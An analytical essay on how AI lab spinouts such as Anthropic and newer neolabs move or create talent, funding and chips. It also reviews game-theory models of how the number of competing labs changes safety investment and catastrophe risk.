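Microsoft had relied on OpenAI as its AI lab, but it used the team it hired from Inflection to build up its own. By 2026 that lab was able to recruit staff from DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). So a spinout that fails as a company can still help create a competitor inside the firm that hires its people. Microsoft could have afforded to build up its lab without Inflection, but it would have needed to find a team somewhere else.

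Meta did something similar without a spinout. After a disappointing model launch, it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*). Scale mainly prepared training data for other companies' models, so Meta was buying a leader and some expertise more than a rival lab.

Founders can also return to the labs they left. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped build, and then co-founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back, and made him co-leader of its Gemini models. He left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). This second departure gave a competitor an experienced leader without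 creating a new company. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, likewise returned to OpenAI in January 2026, although their company continued without them.

Other spinouts avoid competing directly with the frontier labs by choosing a narrower aim. Ineffable wants to reach superintelligence through *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It does not try to match the leading chatbots. Mirendil and Discovery Loop focus on scientific research. Such companies take researchers from the frontier labs without offering customers a substitute for Claude or ChatGPT.

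A spinout's narrow aim may not last. Anthropic, for example, did not keep its early preference for research over products. Kumar (2026), in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*, reports that Discovery Loop is also interested in using AI to create more powerful AI. A system that did this well would worry every frontier lab, whatever it was first built for.

### xAI, from contender to supplier

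xAI shows why counting companies can be misleading. It reached the frontier quickly, with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Musk merged it into SpaceX in February 2026. A merger like this removes a company from the list without necessarily removing a competitor, because the new owner may give the lab more money than it had before.

In May, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic." Anthropic was short of chips because it had planned for usage to grow tenfold, but in the first quarter usage was growing at an annual rate of 80 times. xAI kept a second supercomputer, Colossus 2, for its own work, although the deal made it look as if xAI was dropping out of the race.

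An analyst told Axios that Musk had built more capacity than Grok's users needed. Axios also relayed a report that the company was getting only 11% of its chips' potential output, though outsiders could not tell how much of the shortfall came from a lack of customers and how much from inefficient use. Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* argued in its summary that Musk would not have made the deal if he had been ahead.

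A few months later, however, xAI was clearly still competing. Its Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on Artificial Analysis' index and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max. SpaceX had also agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. One portfolio manager told Axios that he still would not say xAI and Meta had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic got a great deal of computing power from a competitor that continued to improve. Musk's investment in chips had seemed to give Anthropic another rival, but for a while it also relieved the biggest constraint on Anthropic's growth. Similarly, in 2024 OpenAI took over capacity originally intended for Musk. Even when the field splits into more firms, chips don't necessarily stay with the company that ordered them.

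The lease is also hard to classify as either moving computing capacity or creating it. If Colossus 1 was mostly idle, letting Anthropic use it added working capacity to frontier AI without any new chips. If xAI would soon have filled it, the lease only moved capacity from one lab to another. The timing suggests that it was mostly idle, since SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and would have had to explain an expensive asset that earned little.

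### Where the people came from

At first, a spinout almost always moves talent from an existing lab. All four of Discovery Loop's founders came from Google. Ineffable lists seven founders, including Silver, and five of them had worked at DeepMind. Most of Anthropic's founding group would very probably have worked on frontier AI in 2021 even without the split.

Anthropic's later growth is harder to classify. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki found that Anthropic's staff in these roles had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, against 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Over four years, those rates would multiply Anthropic's technical staff by about 40, OpenAI's by 15 and DeepMind's by 2.6. Even if the people who left OpenAI had been all of Anthropic's technical staff in 2022, they would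 now be about one in forty.

The other thirty-nine may still include people from frontier AI. Anthropic has kept hiring from its rivals, and in the year to August 2026 it was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, taking a quarter of them, compared with 21% for Meta and 14% for OpenAI. No reliable public breakdown of Anthropic's staff by previous employer seems to exist, so the share from OpenAI is unknown.

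Zeki's figures do allow a rough calculation for the leading labs as a group. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind hired about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Taken together, these four labs therefore hired at least twice as many people as they lost. Even if everyone who left one of them went straight to another, those moves could account for at most half of their hiring, so at least half of the new people came from outside the four. (The periods don't match exactly, which makes this an estimate.)

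Some of those outsiders came from other AI companies, and many would have found their way into AI without Anthropic. Dario Amodei said this in 2023 about the physicists he had hired. The calculation shows that the field's workforce has grown a lot, which is consistent with spinouts bringing new people into it. But it can't show how much of the growth a spinout caused, because a larger OpenAI might have hired many of the same people.

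OpenAI hired many times more people than it lost, but headcount is weaker evidence of whether it replaced their skill. Zeki's figures are particularly weak on this point because they exclude managers and executives, and so would probably have left out Amodei.

DeepMind probably gained specialists in language and multimodal models over twelve months, even though their share of its staff fell. They made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined, which Zeki called a net loss. But if DeepMind was hiring two people for each one who left, it lost about 19 of these specialists in every hundred departures and gained about 31 in the two hundred arrivals. Losing the best of them could still hurt. Thirteen of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper have left, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic. When reporters asked about the departures,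 Demis Hassabis replied that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench", according to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*.

### What a wider study of AI workers found

A much larger dataset gives some background, though it can't settle the question. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms, and counted an AI move when someone left an AI job at one company for a job at another. They built separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

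AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the top tenth of firms by number of AI hires went from making 55.8% of those hires to making 73%. Firms that had already hired many AI workers also attracted a more than proportional share of the next ones. The researchers modeled a firm's pull on new hires as *k*^α, where *k* is the number of AI workers it has already hired. If α is 1, a firm with ten times the past hires has ten times the pull. In the United States α was 1.046, so such a firm had about eleven times the pull, and in Southeast Asia α was 1.239, so it had about seventeen times. For other workers, α was below 1 in all three regions.

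The firms at the center nevertheless changed more often than in other kinds of work. Li and colleagues ranked firms with *PageRank*, a measure that gives a firm more weight when it hires from other well-connected firms, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, about 73% of firms in the AI core stayed there from one year to the next, compared with about 90% in the core for other workers. Firms outside the core were also roughly three times as likely to enter it in AI as in other work. This is consistent with a field in which newcomers can displace established employers. However, the American network for 2022 contained 2,255 firms, so its core had more than two hundred. Turnover in a group that large is weak evidence of whether anyone can break into a group of three or four frontier labs.

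The researchers also found that firms ranked higher in the network tended to be worth more. A one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's AI PageRank was associated with a value about 2.3% higher the following year, after controlling for the size of its AI workforce and its finances. Firms that jumped up the ranking became about 10% more valuable over the following years than similar firms that didn't. The link need not be causal, since promising firms may attract both workers and investors, but it suggests why an incumbent might pay heavily to win back someone like Shazeer.

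A more basic limitation for spinouts is that the study includes only publicly listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private throughout the period. Shazeer dropped out of the network when he left Google for his own startup. The data also end in 2022, just as ChatGPT was changing what AI researchers could earn, and the keyword method counts a bank's data scientist alongside someone who trains frontier models. The study supports the idea that talent gathers where talent already is, but it does not show whether a walkout creates new talent or merely moves it.

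### Where the money and chips came from

Some of Anthropic's early funding looks like money that would not otherwise have gone to a frontier lab. In 2022, the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his companies invested about $500 million. Bankman-Fried was interested in AI safety and gave to related causes, so a company founded over safety concerns could appeal to him in a way that OpenAI, with Microsoft behind it, probably could not. It is less clear whether Dustin Moskovitz's money was also new to frontier labs, because his philanthropic organization had already granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

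Much larger sums came from technology companies. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google had committed about $3 billion by early 2025. Amazon had no leading lab of its own, and OpenAI was closely tied to Microsoft. Backing Anthropic gave Amazon a major customer for its cloud business and its AI chips. Without Anthropic, Amazon might have funded another lab, built one or spent less, so at least part of the $8 billion would probably not have gone to frontier AI otherwise.

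Google is the more puzzling backer, because it already owned DeepMind and could in principle have spent the money on its own models. But its AI budget does not seem to have been tight enough to force a choice. Li and colleagues note that Alphabet expected to spend $175–185 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025. A few billion dollars for Anthropic would be small by comparison, and Google could expect Anthropic to pay some of it back for cloud computing.

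This circular flow makes investment totals a poor measure of new resources. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, which spends it all renting that company's chips. The lab has raised $1 billion, but the field has gained computing power only if the cloud company builds capacity it would not otherwise have built, or rents out chips that would otherwise have been used outside AI. If it only takes chips away from its own AI team, the investment just moves computing power within the field.

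In the short run, a spinout probably shifts the best chips between labs rather than adding to the supply, because the factories that make them can't expand within a few months. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, are an example. In a forum comment on *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov predicted that OpenAI, without large numbers of TPUs, might need until 2028 or 2029 to serve models of the size that Google and Anthropic could offer in 2026–2027. He described TPUs as a crucial resource that Google had given to a competitor. If he is right, Google strengthened Anthropic and somewhat set back its own models, and Anthropic's 2021 split from OpenAI affected who got the chips more than how many there were.

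Over several years, Anthropic's unexpectedly fast growth gave suppliers a strong reason to build more chip factories and data centers. Some of its customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google, but that is less likely for those who came because Claude did something its rivals couldn't yet do. Anthropic probably started with chips that other companies would have used, and a growing share of its chips probably would not have been made without its demand.

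The same distinction applies to the neolabs. Khosla Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's round, was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed, which also invested in the round, had backed Anthropic. Their money might otherwise have gone to an existing lab. Alphabet's contribution is an even clearer case of redirected funding, since it came from the company the founders had just left.

### How much a few researchers matter

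If computing power drives AI progress, a dozen people leaving a lab should matter only to the extent that they can obtain chips. They may matter far more if progress comes from better methods, because they take those methods with them.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for research. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing the training took. Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish had led the 2020 research at OpenAI on how models improve with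 scale, so they were unlikely to underrate computing power out of ignorance.

McCandlish, also a co-founder, made the same point that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that Anthropic believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, though it could not see their data. That belief flatters Anthropic, but McCandlish used the figures to argue for a lower regulatory threshold that would cover more of the company's own models, and he acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors.

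Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* explains that, in Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference came from later training, chiefly reinforcement learning. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 after pretraining but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons show that a lab could improve its models considerably without a better pretrained model, but they do not isolate the effect of better ideas, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power.

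*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a lab needs only a sixth as much computation to reach the same ability a year later. If a group left a leading lab to found a company, and its new competitors' methods were a year behind its own, those competitors would need six times as much computation for the same result. That is a large advantage for a startup with little money, and it supports the acceleration view's claim that a small group can create a contender.

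The advantage also disappears quickly, and can be gone before the departing researchers finish training their first large model. If the parent's methods keep improving at that rate and the group learns nothing new, a year later the group will need six times as much computation as the parent. A spinout therefore has to keep inventing, which requires staff and a lot of chips for experiments.

There are other reasons not to give too much weight to the people who left. Kaplan's claim was about most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Many improvements in method also help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes a small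 training run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one four times as efficient. A researcher who knew that technique would be worth much more to a company that could afford the large run.

The ten spinouts fit this fairly well. Sutskever had as strong a research record as anyone who left for Anthropic, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, had plenty of money by most standards, but it has not become a contender by the rule above. Anthropic and xAI, which have become contenders, raised tens of billions of dollars. But success also attracts money, so the comparison doesn't prove that money made the difference. Sutskever also set out to avoid the pressure of selling products, so his company is a poor test of how far talent alone can go.

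Kaplan's finding may not apply to the people who left in 2020 either. OpenAI had published much of what they knew about scaling, but reading the papers did not give other companies a team that had already made the expensive mistakes.

That kind of experience may matter less as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic now estimates that Claude leads a quarter of the work of building its next models, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A lab with plenty of chips can use them to run AI researchers as well as to train models, so losing a human researcher does less harm. AI's growing role in research also makes it harder for founders to leave and start a new company. Axios notes that the leading labs have stronger models they have not released, and a group that leaves in 2026 loses access to them.

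## What race models say about adding or dividing labs

A split that only moves people and chips from one company to another may still change how labs use them. With one more rival, a lab might move chips from safety research to capability research, or shorten its tests. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2021 without the walkout, so economists and AI researchers have built simple game-theory models in which labs trade safety for speed, and worked out what the labs would do as the number of labs changes.

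### Teams that gamble with safety

Much of this work builds on a game in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the game, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

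A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, differences in skill decide most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

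If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, so it also loses *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

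When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, this is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has little to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

Only the product of *e* and *n* matters in the formula, so going from two teams to three does as much damage as a 50% rise in enmity. A split that begins with a quarrel may do both. (Enmity here means how much a team would mind the other side winning, which is narrower than personal dislike. A founder who thinks his old employer can't be trusted with powerful AI has plenty of it.)

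More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own skill but nobody else's, skilled teams feel secure and only weak ones take risks. A weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too, which happens less often when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% when skill matters little (*μ* = 1), but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when skill matters a lot (*μ* = 5).

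That benefit disappears if everyone knows everyone's skill. The most skilled team then always wins, and it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from about 10% to 22%.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams. They thought dividing them would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams did not remember each other's capabilities. A walkout clearly fails that condition. Amodei had directed OpenAI's research, so he knew how capable his new rival was when he started Anthropic.

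*To regulate or not* (2019) gives another reason to worry about the number of teams. In its game, some teams cut corners whatever the others do. A larger field is more likely to contain at least one of them, and that team wins. If one team in five were like this, 36% of two-team races and 67% of five-team races would include at least one. However, this calculation treats each new team as a random draw, which doesn't fit people who leave a lab because they think it is careless.

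The game by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't model time, so it can show labs giving up safety but not AI arriving sooner. It also gives each new team its own skill without reducing that of the others, so it is a poor model of people leaving one lab to start another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong's payoffs imply a disaster hurts every team equally. That is reasonable for extinction, but a smaller accident would hurt the responsible lab most, so the game leaves out one reason for labs to be careful.

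### Dividing a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in doom but delays its arrival. In the model, when more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed. This raises both total speed and the *conditional doom risk*, the chance of doom given that somebody reaches AGI.

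In this model, a split can speed up a race without adding any chips. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that two firms have 50 units of resources each and put half into speed, for a total of 50. If the same resources are divided among four firms with 25 units each, and each firm puts 60% into speed, the total rises to 60 and the amount left for safety falls from 50 to 40.

The model also has a *critical market size*, below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, a lab leader who warns about AI while building it is not necessarily a hypocrite and may sincerely want rules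 that slow everyone down.

Bigger budgets per firm always bring AGI closer. With few firms, they can also reduce conditional doom risk, because firms spend part of the money on safety, but they increase that risk once the number of firms exceeds the critical size.

A plausible reason for the reversal is that firms on the two sides of the cutoff differ in whether they want AGI delayed. A firm that expects to gain from AGI gives up some safety to reach it sooner. If every firm has more resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so the firm has less reason to trade safety for speed. A firm that expects to lose from AGI welcomes delay, which is one reason for it to put resources into safety instead of speed. That reason weakens when every firm's budget grows, because the firm's own restraint then delays AGI by less.

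A split that divides existing resources between labs adds a rival and leaves each firm with a smaller budget. Both changes make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms. In a crowded field, the smaller budgets reduce the danger, but the split still raises the risk overall.

Real splits also waste resources on duplicated experiments and training runs. A split makes AI arrive earlier only if the shift toward speed outweighs this waste.

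### Adding labs that bring their own chips

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models adding labs rather than dividing existing ones, since each new lab comes with its own computing power. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A higher share for capability research ends the takeoff sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the later, more dangerous AI models safe.

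A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. The other symbols are:

- *N*, the number of labs;
- *r*, the monthly discount rate, which measures the labs' impatience;
- *κ*, the contest's sensitivity to speed (each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718);
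- *V*, the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the hazard added up over the whole takeoff.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if *V* reaches a minimum level, which Gan calls the lab's *hurdle*. Comparing what a lab loses and gains by finishing one month sooner gives its hurdle.

1. Each lab carries 1/*N* of the industry's hazard in Gan's baseline, so the lab's hurry adds *V*/*N* to the total.
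2. Finishing sooner gains it *r*, because it discounts its payoff by one month less.
3. A lab level with its rivals wins the prize with probability 1/*N*, and a month's lead raises that probability by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying by Π and dividing by the lab's expected stake, *B* + Π/*N*, gives a proportional gain of *κ*(*N* − 1)Π / [*N*(Π + *NB*)].

Setting the loss equal to the two gains and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle:

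*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)Π / (Π + *NB*).

If one rule set the same research share for all labs, no lab would gain a lead by hurrying. The labs together would bear the whole hazard, and their hurdle would be just *r*.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and Π at three times *B*. With these values, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs (0.5 + 7.5 × 3/5), about 8.3% for three (0.75 + 7.5 × 6/6) and 10.6% for four (1 + 7.5 × 9/7).

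| | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four labs, the research share reaches its maximum, because 5% of computing power always goes to safety. The row for three labs is an assumption, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three racing labs would pick a research share of 50%. If the contest were half as sensitive to speed, three labs would put only 8% into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. The direction of the change from row to row is therefore more informative than any figure in the table.

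Racing labs create a higher chance of catastrophe than they would under the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only its own share of the hazard. Removing the competition alone would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing about 91% of the gap. But if labs already counted all the hazard from their own research, removing the competition would close only 39% of the original gap. Because the two causes multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct way to divide the added risk between them.

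The baseline also contains an odd assumption. Because each lab carries 1/*N* of the hazard, a fourth lab makes the first three less dangerous at any given speed. Gan tries a version in which each lab's hazard is fixed at the level it had with three labs. The hurdle becomes

*V* = 3*r* + 3*κ*(1 − 1/*N*)Π / (Π + *NB*).

With the same numbers, it is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each one slows down a little because an extra rival reduces every lab's chance at the prize and makes the prize a smaller part of what the industry stands to lose. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs can go wrong.

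A new lab with its own chips and models presumably brings its own dangers, so this version seems closer to the real creation of a lab. The third lab also looks much less important here, raising the hurdle by less than one point, compared with more than three in the baseline.

Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff also allows a rough test of pure relocation, although Gan doesn't run one. In the formula, speed depends only on how much computing power goes into research, so halving a lab's chips has the same effect as halving its research share. Suppose a lab with a 50% research share, which would finish in 18 months, splits into two equal halves. Each half would need 22.1 months at the same share. Even at the maximum share of 95%, each would need about 18.3 months, so under this formula a lab that already puts at least half its computing power into research can't finish sooner by splitting.

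Relocation can instead speed up a race if the labs had been holding back before the split. Two labs with research shares of 11% need 27.7 months to finish. If one of them divides and the extra rivalry raises all three labs' shares to 50%, the two halves finish in 22.1 months and the undivided lab in 18. Gan's shares apply to equal labs, and unequal ones would choose somewhat different shares.

### The second lab and the third

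Polborn, one of the joint paper's three contributors, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. The danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Two competitors are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness, provided that no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

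Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because their games differ in who can cause a disaster. In the Armstrong game, a team's safety matters only if that team wins, so a team with many rivals has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's, a reckless player can kill everyone, itself included, whether or not it would have won. The danger a player adds by being slightly less careful stays the same however many rivals it has, while the advantage it gains shrinks. Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab resembles Polborn's game in this respect, which helps explain why its hurdle also falls once the field is large enough.

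The table compares the formulas to show how far the games agree. The column for Armstrong and colleagues uses the game in which no player knows anyone's skill. Polborn's column assumes that players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and that small differences in strength matter a great deal.

| Number of labs | Armstrong and colleagues: chance of disaster | Polborn: chance of catastrophe | Gan, baseline: hurdle | Gan, fixed hazard per lab: hurdle |
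|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 50% | 42% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 39% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 75% | 35% | 10.6% | 8.0% |

In every column, adding the second lab makes the largest change. If Google and OpenAI were the only contenders before the 2021 walkout, then founding OpenAI turned a monopoly into a race, and Anthropic was the third lab. A third lab makes things worse in some of the games but not in others. This weakens critics' case for blaming Anthropic more than OpenAI for the race, at least if that case relies only on the number of labs.

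Polborn's percentages are for the safest outcome the players could sustain. It is also always possible for every player to be completely reckless, because no player can make the world safer by being careful alone.

### What a cautious lab can change

Polborn's result is discouraging for anyone who founds a lab to set an example. A player that is stricter than the loosest one gives up some chance of winning without reducing the danger, so it does better by loosening its own rules. In every stable outcome where players don't choose at random, all players end up equally loose, at a level determined by the most reckless one. A careful newcomer would drift to the same level as its rivals even if it still cared about safety.

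Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should also slow down if a firm can convince them that it will move more carefully. Both results depend on rivals believing the promise of caution. A government project that doesn't need to sell anything can make a believable promise fairly easily, but a company that has to satisfy investors may find it hard.

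Gan calculates that if one of three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut their capability shares from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Most of it comes from the cautious lab's own cutback, since the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61% even if its rivals did not react.

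It is more informative to compare a spinout with a world in which it never existed. If the cautious lab puts 10% of its computing power into research, a fifth of the racing level, Gan's figure is 68%, which is better than the 75% for three ordinary racers but worse than the 53% for two. This comparison is rough because of how the baseline divides the hazard. So a moderately careful lab helps if it replaces a careless one, but does harm if there would otherwise have been no third lab. The combined effect of the replacement and careful-lab views depended on the same condition.

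Small acts of restraint might backfire by making rivals speed up. When all labs are nearly equal and one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is 3, which equals the ratio Gan uses, so rivals wouldn't react to a small change. With four labs the threshold is 8, so at the same ratio rivals would speed up.

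A careful lab can also do research that makes everyone safer. In Gan's model, if every lab learned 25% more from safety research each month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share to 61%, and the chance would be 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, labs lost between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by speeding up. Most of the benefit of shared safety research therefore remains in the model, which counts in favor of the careful-lab view.

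Whether labs would ever stop may depend more on trust than on how many labs there are. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. While the danger is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the danger is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both described roughly this preference at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when they said they would favor a pause that every competitor joined.

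If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, and the argument also works for more than two firms. They may race until disaster strikes if the news travels too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that its rival would never stop. Faster news doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

This kind of coordination is harder when a new lab's founders left their old one out of distrust. Each new lab also adds a company that might not stop. If rivals' choices are independent, someone who is 90% confident that any one rival will stop can be only 81% confident that two will both stop, and 66% confident that four all will.

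### Falling behind

Most spinouts begin well behind their parent, so how trailing labs behave matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a pattern of play in which the trailing firm always races. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A new lab that closes the gap quickly would cut that pause short. This could happen even if both companies sincerely wanted to avoid a disaster.

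*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a position. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

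The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, but winners could lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of risk tolerance did not predict players' choices.

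The findings in the paper's title come from a later exploration of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was imitation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. The effect of being ahead was less clear. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result barely passed the usual test of statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and failed it when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was no longer associated with safer choices.

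The experiment better supports the idea that risk-taking spreads from one competitor to another than the idea that falling behind causes it. It can't show the effect of adding a competitor, because every race had exactly two players. Unsafe players also risked only their own winnings, whereas the labs in most of these games endanger each other.

### How a real split differs

The labs in Gan's calculations are identical, but a new spinout is much smaller than its parent. If Anthropic in 2021 had little chance of winning the race, it barely changed OpenAI's odds and gave OpenAI little reason to hurry. The pressure would have come later, as Anthropic caught up. Losing staff to a spinout can also weaken the parent enough to give another lab a longer lead. In the version of Armstrong's game where each lab knows every lab's skill, that longer lead would make the race safer for a while.

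Most of the games have a single prize, but Gan's lets every surviving lab keep a business worth *B*, and Polborn's can also describe companies that share a market. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have both built enormous businesses, so coming second has not been a disaster so far. If labs expected this to continue, they would have less reason to give up safety for a lead of a few months. But they may not expect it, since an AI that could do its own research might give the leader a permanent advantage.

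In Gan's model, each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever its rivals do, so the model leaves out the extra chips that suppliers build to meet a successful spinout's demand. Labs in the model also never lease data centers to each other or merge into larger companies.

Gan's percentages would be misleading as estimates of what any actual split did. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three racing labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, a research share of 50% is not the labs' best choice at any value of *κ*.

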